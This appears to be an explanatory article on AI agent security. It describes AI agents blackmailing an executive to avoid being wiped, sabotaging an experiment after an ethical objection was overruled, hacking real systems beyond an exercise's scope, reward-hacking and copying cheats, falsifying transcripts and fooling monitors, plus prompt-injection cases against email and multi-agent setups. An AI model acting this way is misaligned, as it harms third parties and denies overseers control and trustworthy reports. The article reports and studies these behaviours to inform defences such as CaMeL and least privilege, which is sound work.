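An agent is complicit, as the term is used here, if it registered the harm, could have done something else, and went ahead. It doesn't need to be greedy, resentful or out to hurt anyone. Investigators can look for complicity by reading what the model wrote, checking what alternatives it had, and testing whether it acts differently when they change the evidence of harm.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that misses the harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and acts anyway. Clearer information might be enough for a model that missed the harm, but would do little for one that had already recognised it.

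Placing an incident on the spectrum can take a lot of work. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined security exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and they attacked real systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. One of those systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

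In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to believe the real targets were part of the simulation, which would put the incidents near the deceived end. It later decided this claim was too strong, after its researchers had read the models' reasoning more closely, asked the models questions at different points in the recorded runs, examined their internal activity, and rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence.

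Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated in its written reasoning, which supported the innocent explanation. But when the researchers showed the same tool results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies classified 79% of them as evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly wrote that the system was real in about 1% of cases.

The researchers also reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of the reruns, as before. This suggests that Mythos 5 noticed something was wrong and continued. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

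Claude Opus 4.7 seems closer to the deceived end. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, partly because the company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

A reminder to stay within the task's scope made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. Anthropic suspects that the model was partly just continuing what it had already started, which would have little to do with motives.

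These methods are imprecise. The model's answers changed with the wording of the questions, and the reruns couldn't reproduce the original conditions exactly. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, although it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, examine the incidents.

### The blackmail experiments of 2025

In the Mythos 5 incident, somebody had told the model to hack something. *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 study by Anthropic and its collaborators, tested models that had no such instruction. In its best-known scenario, a model working as an agent at a simulated company learned that an executive planned to wipe it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive dropped the plan, though nobody had told them to use this information.

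jeybird248, in *Literature Review*, gives the number of models as 16 and lists corporate espionage and letting a person die among the other harmful behaviours. The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's. When they removed the threats to the model and its goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* puts the blackmail rate at up to 96%, for Claude Opus 4.

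The scenario can be criticised as contrived, because it gave the model a secret, a deadline and few other ways to avoid being wiped. A model might also have suspected a test. These are good reasons not to treat 96% as an estimate of how often real agents would blackmail people, but they are weaker objections to the narrower finding that a model can choose blackmail without anyone suggesting it. Lynch and colleagues mention a similar case that has since happened outside a laboratory, in which a volunteer rejected an agent's proposed change to a free software project and the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to force a reversal.

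Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the original test. But a perfect score can partly reflect training on similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after such training, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training. Anthropic had better results when it trained models to explain why one action was better than another. In one experiment, training on examples of good behaviour alone cut misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, while examples that also discussed the model's values cut it to 3%.

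Lynch and colleagues found new failures in a deliberate search. In one scenario, an AI laboratory overruled an agent's ethical objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. The other 11 models interfered secretly in only one of their combined 220 runs, though many interfered openly. In another scenario, a company founder wanted help hiding a payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

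These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers adjusted the scenarios against some models more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment about as often in the runs where it didn't write this, but with so few runs, that is weak evidence.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Those experiments mostly tested agents one at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined whether agents pick up rule-breaking from each other. The rule-breaking was reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 12,000 separate agents. The reported total of 20,111 counts an agent again in each round.

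Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade workarounds and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

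In the first round, 33% of the agents in teams cheated without an example, since there was no code to see yet. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents in teams did. The sentence also explains why one of the models in the table below cheated so often before it saw any cheats.

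| Model | No accepted cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw that another agent's cheat had been accepted, so agents don't inevitably copy each other.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the cheat may show an agent a method that works. Evidence supports both. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which suggests permission matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

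Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Agents saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although those networks had a planted cheater too. If the 2% figure includes those agents, part of the gap comes from the difference between the two problems, not from the neighbours.

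Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming tasks, and ran about 80% of the agents on a single model. A Google DeepMind experiment suggests that the pattern isn't limited to those conditions. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that an agent working on mathematical proofs found, by itself, a loophole in the checking program. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found and reused the fraudulent ones.

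### How far an agent resembles a human insider

The closest human equivalent to such an agent is an employee who abuses legitimate access. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls a misaligned agent an "agentic insider threat" and considers the analogy "precise". The insider it describes does valuable work and passes security checks, but has absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals, which causes trouble only in unfamiliar conditions.

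The survey defines the threat as an agent that behaves well in tests, and only because of that definition is it true that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. Lynch and colleagues found many agents that misbehaved in their tests. Still, Anthropic acknowledges that its own testing gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's.

Companies deter employees with the threat of dismissal or prosecution, and may watch for debts or grievances. An agent has no salary to lose and no debts. But the experiments suggest other warning signs, such as an impossible task, a conflict between the agent's goal and the company's, or another agent that has cheated successfully. A company could look for these in an agent's instructions and shared files.

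Agents are easier to investigate than employees in one respect. Investigators can return an agent to the moment before it broke a rule, change one fact and see what happens, as Anthropic did repeatedly with Mythos 5.

Dismissing an employee largely removes the risk from that person, but shutting down an agent achieves much less, because a replacement running on the same model starts with the same tendencies.

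### Responding when there is nobody to evict

After a break-in, a company typically removes the intruder, cancels stolen credentials and works out when the intrusion began. Replit had no intruder to remove, because its agent was using access that the service had given it. Cancelling that access would also have ended the agent's help with the database.

A July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows how removing intruders can fail to stop an attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests, some of them impossible. The agents found a way to message each other, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They mainly wanted to learn how to fool the program they thought would score them. They were intruders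 from Hugging Face's point of view, but nobody had hijacked them. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway.

OpenAI had already tried to clean up after an earlier episode by replacing the internal system that agents had used to exchange messages. The replacement, on 6 July, erased what they had written. OpenAI approved new experiments the next day, and by 8 July agents were communicating again. Replacing a compromised system removes an intruder's foothold, but these agents didn't need their old messages to start again.

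The agents may not have been typical. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that they probably found the messages only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

Cancelling credentials did help Hugging Face lock out the remaining agents on 13 July, but it did not change whatever had led them to attack.

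The start of the rule-breaking is also hard to date. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. If a tendency develops gradually in training, investigators can't pick a date and trust everything the agent did before it. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity for others.

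The records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, although every example they found was a small, obvious test. Anthropic found that one kind of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written claim that it was in a simulation.

Some responses still work, but the right one depends on the cause. If an agent is copying something it has read, a fresh start may help. In Vaid's study, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. If training caused the behavior, the developer has to correct the model, and its customers can only restrict it or switch to another. Replit could act without knowing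 the cause, because separating the databases protects the data whatever made the agent delete it.

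## CaMeL and other limits on what a hijacked agent can do

Much of the 2024 guidance on living off the land relies on judging whether a session looks malicious. Defenders can instead limit in advance what any session can do, whoever or whatever steers it, as Replit's separate databases do. This suits those who assume, as Schneier and David C advise, that an attacker's text will sometimes reach the model. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may get an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorised.

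The crudest way to limit a hijacked agent is to take away tools, such as email, which prevents leaks by email but also stops the agent from answering messages. CaMeL, a more precise system that Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets the agent keep its tools but prevents untrusted text from determining which ones it uses.

### How CaMeL handles an email

Part of CaMeL's design came from Simon Willison, who explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In 2023 he proposed dividing an assistant's work between a privileged model, which can use tools but never reads outside content, and a quarantined model, which reads outside content but has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, conventional software that runs the privileged model's plan and tracks where each piece of information came from.

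Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the caterer's latest email and send the summary to Priya, a colleague. The privileged model receives this request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program with four steps:

| Step | What carries it out | Origin of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up Priya's address | The user's contacts | The user |
| Fetch the caterer's latest email | The email tool | The caterer |
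| Summarise the email | The quarantined model | The caterer |
| Send the summary to Priya | The email tool, if the rules allow it | |

The interpreter runs the steps in order and labels each result with its origin. The summary gets the same label as the email, because the quarantined model wrote it from the caterer's words. Before the last step, the interpreter applies the rule for sending email, which typically allows a message only if the recipient's address came from a trusted source, as Priya's did. Labels can also record who may read something, so a second rule could check whether Priya may see what the caterer wrote.

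Suppose someone has added a line to the email telling the assistant to forward the user's other messages. The quarantined model may obey, but it can only produce text. The privileged model wrote the plan before the quarantined model read the email, and the plan has no step for forwarding messages. The added line could still spoil the summary, for example by making it give Priya the wrong price.

The labels matter more if the user asks the assistant to send the summary to an address mentioned in the email. The plan is still sound, but a malicious email could supply any address. The CaMeL paper points out that Willison's two-model design has this weakness. In CaMeL, the address carries the email's label, so the rule blocks the message from being sent automatically, and the software can ask the user first.

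Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees against prompt injection, and liked that it doesn't use more AI to detect attacks. He thinks a detector that catches 99% of attacks isn't good enough, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

### The cost in completed tasks

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo, the testing framework that the US AI Safety Institute also used, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. However, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the paper's own system. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL for the comparison, and they had an interest in their own system doing well.

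*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In at least 17 of the others, CaMeL's rules blocked the agent even though there was no attack.

Other tasks fail because the model has to write the whole plan before it knows what it will find. An ordinary agent that discovers it needs one more file can open it, but CaMeL can follow only the paths in its plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that this caused most of the failures in their tests. CaMeL is also a poor fit for requests such as doing whatever the project manager's email says, because the necessary steps are in text that it keeps away from the planner.

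CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for models that plan well. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, which CaMeL's developers acknowledge is a burden. Ordinary users may not be good at it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote their own policies for an agent with people who approved its actions one at a time. Among the first participants recruited, the policy writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions that went beyond the task). Only 16 of those participants wrote policies, but the result was similar after the researchers recruited more.

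### Gaps that researchers tackled in 2026

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its protection can fail when agents pass requests to each other, as they did with the inbox of invoices. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction, which the first agent and the coordinator treated as data and did not follow. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treats the coordinator as its user. The messaging agent therefore obeyed the hidden instruction by also emailing the applicants' details to an outsider.

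Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any such system with two or more agents and an untrusted data source has some request that lets outside text change the plan, so the problem isn't limited to one badly built example. Their version, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel.

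They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so this test can't show that CaMeL makes it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak for GPT-5.5.

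Another gap is that CaMeL's rules examine one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement such as "if the agent opens an incident ticket, it must later resolve or escalate it." Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, instead checks the whole plan before the first step runs and sends it back to the model for correction if it breaks a rule. In a simulation of a security team's work, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of the seven because CaMeL's rules couldn't express them, so the result doesn't measure how often the gap matters.

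Planning ahead is harder still for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because login pages and cookie notices can appear unpredictably. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write fallbacks for them. The average plan contained 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading unprotected models.

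CaMeL also trusts the model that writes the plan. This is reasonable if the danger is a stranger's email, but CaMeL offers less protection against a model that chooses to break rules, like those in the blackmail experiments. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the model may be fully cooperating with an attacker. The agent has to express its actions as a program, and a compiler rejects any program that could send protected data somewhere it shouldn't go. The paper found that agents could write programs that the compiler accepts with no significant loss in performance. Defenders still have to trust the compiler and the library of approved functions, but these behave the same way each time.

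*Bounded Agents* (2026) similarly runs its tests as if an attacker already controlled the model. It inserts the harmful tool call directly and checks whether the surrounding software stops it, so the model's own refusals don't count as successes for the limits. In interactive use, the limits reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points.

A much simpler rule is to take away any tool an attacker could misuse as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, and never give it back. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that this stops a broad class of attacks that each try to cause a single tool call. The guarantee doesn't cover an untrusted planner, or a model that decides when to obey by looking at a secret. If email were one of the removed tools, an assistant under this rule could read the caterer's message and show the user a summary, but it couldn't send the summary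 to Priya.

### OpenClaw with real accounts

Most of these tests used simulated email and files. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to their own files, chats and email, in conditions closer to ordinary use. They ran it on a real server with working email and chat accounts, a web browser and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance, all of which they controlled. They tried 169 attacks through seven channels, with goals such as forwarding a summary of the inbox, turning off the firewall or transferring cryptocurrency.

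Attack success rates ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhao and colleagues identified two recurring failures, one of which was that OpenClaw treated strangers' messages in group chats as trusted. All 15 group-chat attacks worked with all five models, apparently because OpenClaw gave group members' messages the same label as the user's own requests. It labelled tool results differently. Group-chat attacks made up 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Opus 4.6, so correcting the label might protect that model more than further training would.

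In the other failure, the agent followed harmful instructions mixed in with legitimate work, such as an extra item at the end of an ordinary checklist. The choice of model made a large difference here, as attacks through local documents never worked with Opus 4.6 but worked half the time with GLM-5.

Zhao and colleagues then added two layers of protection. The first searches incoming text for signs of prompt injection. The second checks every proposed tool call against rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%. In separate tests on ordinary tasks, the second layer referred eight of 899 tool calls to a person and blocked one.

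An attack counted as stopped if the software referred it to a person, so the 0% figure holds only if that person would have said no. Zhao and colleagues also warn against taking the result as evidence of general protection. They designed the rules, including seven custom ones, for the attacks in their own test, and tried the protection with only one model. Many of the ordinary tasks used tools that the custom rules didn't cover, so a company with more sensitive systems would probably see more interruptions.

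### Meta's Rule of Two

Designers who don't want to rebuild their agent around CaMeL can use a simpler test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and recommends that an agent have no more than two of them in any session:

- It processes untrustworthy content.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Meta intends the rule to apply until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three properties should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" but covers more than leaks of private data, because its third property includes changes such as deleting a file.

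An email assistant would normally be able to read messages from anyone, access real data, and write to anyone without review. Its designer could let it read messages only from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient.

The first option depends on knowing whom to trust. A criminal can take over a friend's email account, and in the invented ServiceNow case, Tom was a colleague. The rule also does little about agents that go wrong without an attacker. Replit's agent might well have complied with the rule, because it apparently read no text from strangers. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and describes it as a supplement to least privilege.

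Many of the most useful assistants need all three properties, so in practice their safety depends on supervision. Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

### How often people check what they approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

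Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, far more than the testers did. But it still only checks whether an action looks harmful, and in a separate test it missed 7% of attacks designed to fool it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

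People are better at deciding whether to approve an agent's actions when they have more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny agents' actions. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, and the agent asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the problem isn't visible in the request.

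| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary request | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions.

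These volunteers were still much more careful than Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that half the actions they saw were unsafe, whereas the testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Real users probably see a mix closer to the testers'. In the study of user-written policies, the groups approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions that the software prompted them about.

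Many people stop reading approval requests or turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. The user had let the agent act without asking in 80 of these, and the request was uninformative in 31, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and proposes that requests show whether the user could undo the action.

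Approval may work better for fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans it presents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often, so they may still be paying attention.

### Which older controls still work

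Least privilege, segmentation and protected logs carry over to agents unchanged, because none of them depends on recognising an attacker. An agent that can't open the payroll database can't leak it, whether through an injected instruction or by mistake. Segmentation divides a network into separate parts, so a company can confine an agent to the part it needs. Companies can also apply least privilege more strictly to agents than to employees, since software can grant an agent access for a single task and withdraw it minutes later. Logs need to be kept where the agent can't alter them, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts in the July 2026 incident.

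An allowlist of programs offers little protection if one of them can run almost any code. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had approved programs of this kind, such as Python, and another 5% had approved every command. A more useful allowlist for an agent would also specify who may receive an email and where the address may come from, much as CaMeL's rules do. Odersky and colleagues point out that even then, an agent might read a secret in one permitted step and send it out in another, so the software has to track the data between steps.

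Baselines need to include the user's request, because an action that is normal for an agent can still do harm, as in the invented ServiceNow case.

Login checks do little against injected text, as EchoLeak showed. Companies still need them to keep out intruders with stolen passwords, including those who would use an agent once inside.

### Harm within permitted actions

An attacker who can't change an agent's instructions may still be able to change the facts it relies on. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes this as feeding an agent wrong answers, so that it appears to do the right task but with false contents. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 108 such attacks, and 49.1% succeeded against an agent with no added defence. A strict version of CaMeL, which also tracks indirect influences on data, stopped them all, but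 the paper cautions that complete rules are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

When a plan allows several steps, false information can also influence which one the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advert. Closing cookie notices was a legitimate part of the plan, but clicking this one took the agent to a malicious website.

Permitted actions can also combine to do something the user has forbidden, such as sending the invoice data to the auditor. Hossain and colleagues built software that tracks where a file's contents came from and blocks the final step if it breaks the user's instructions. For one agent, this cut the share of unsafe actions that went ahead from 43.3% to 5.0%. Some still went ahead partly because the software can miss violations; it detected 89.2% of those in the test.

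An agent can also do harm by failing to act. One of the unsafe plans in the CaMeLoT tests never disconnected an infected computer. A rule that checks each tool call can't catch this, because there is no call to check. Similarly, a summary that leaves out an urgent deadline may not break any rule.

The software that enforces the limits can have flaws. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge a weakness that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identified in CaMeL's interpreter. If an email's contents determine which value the plan uses, the interpreter may still label that value as trusted.

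CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers little protection against someone who has taken over the user's account. An intruder in the position of the Binance hackers could ask for the files directly instead of hiding an instruction in an email, and the privileged model would write a plan to fetch them. The intruder would then be limited mainly by what the account was allowed to access.
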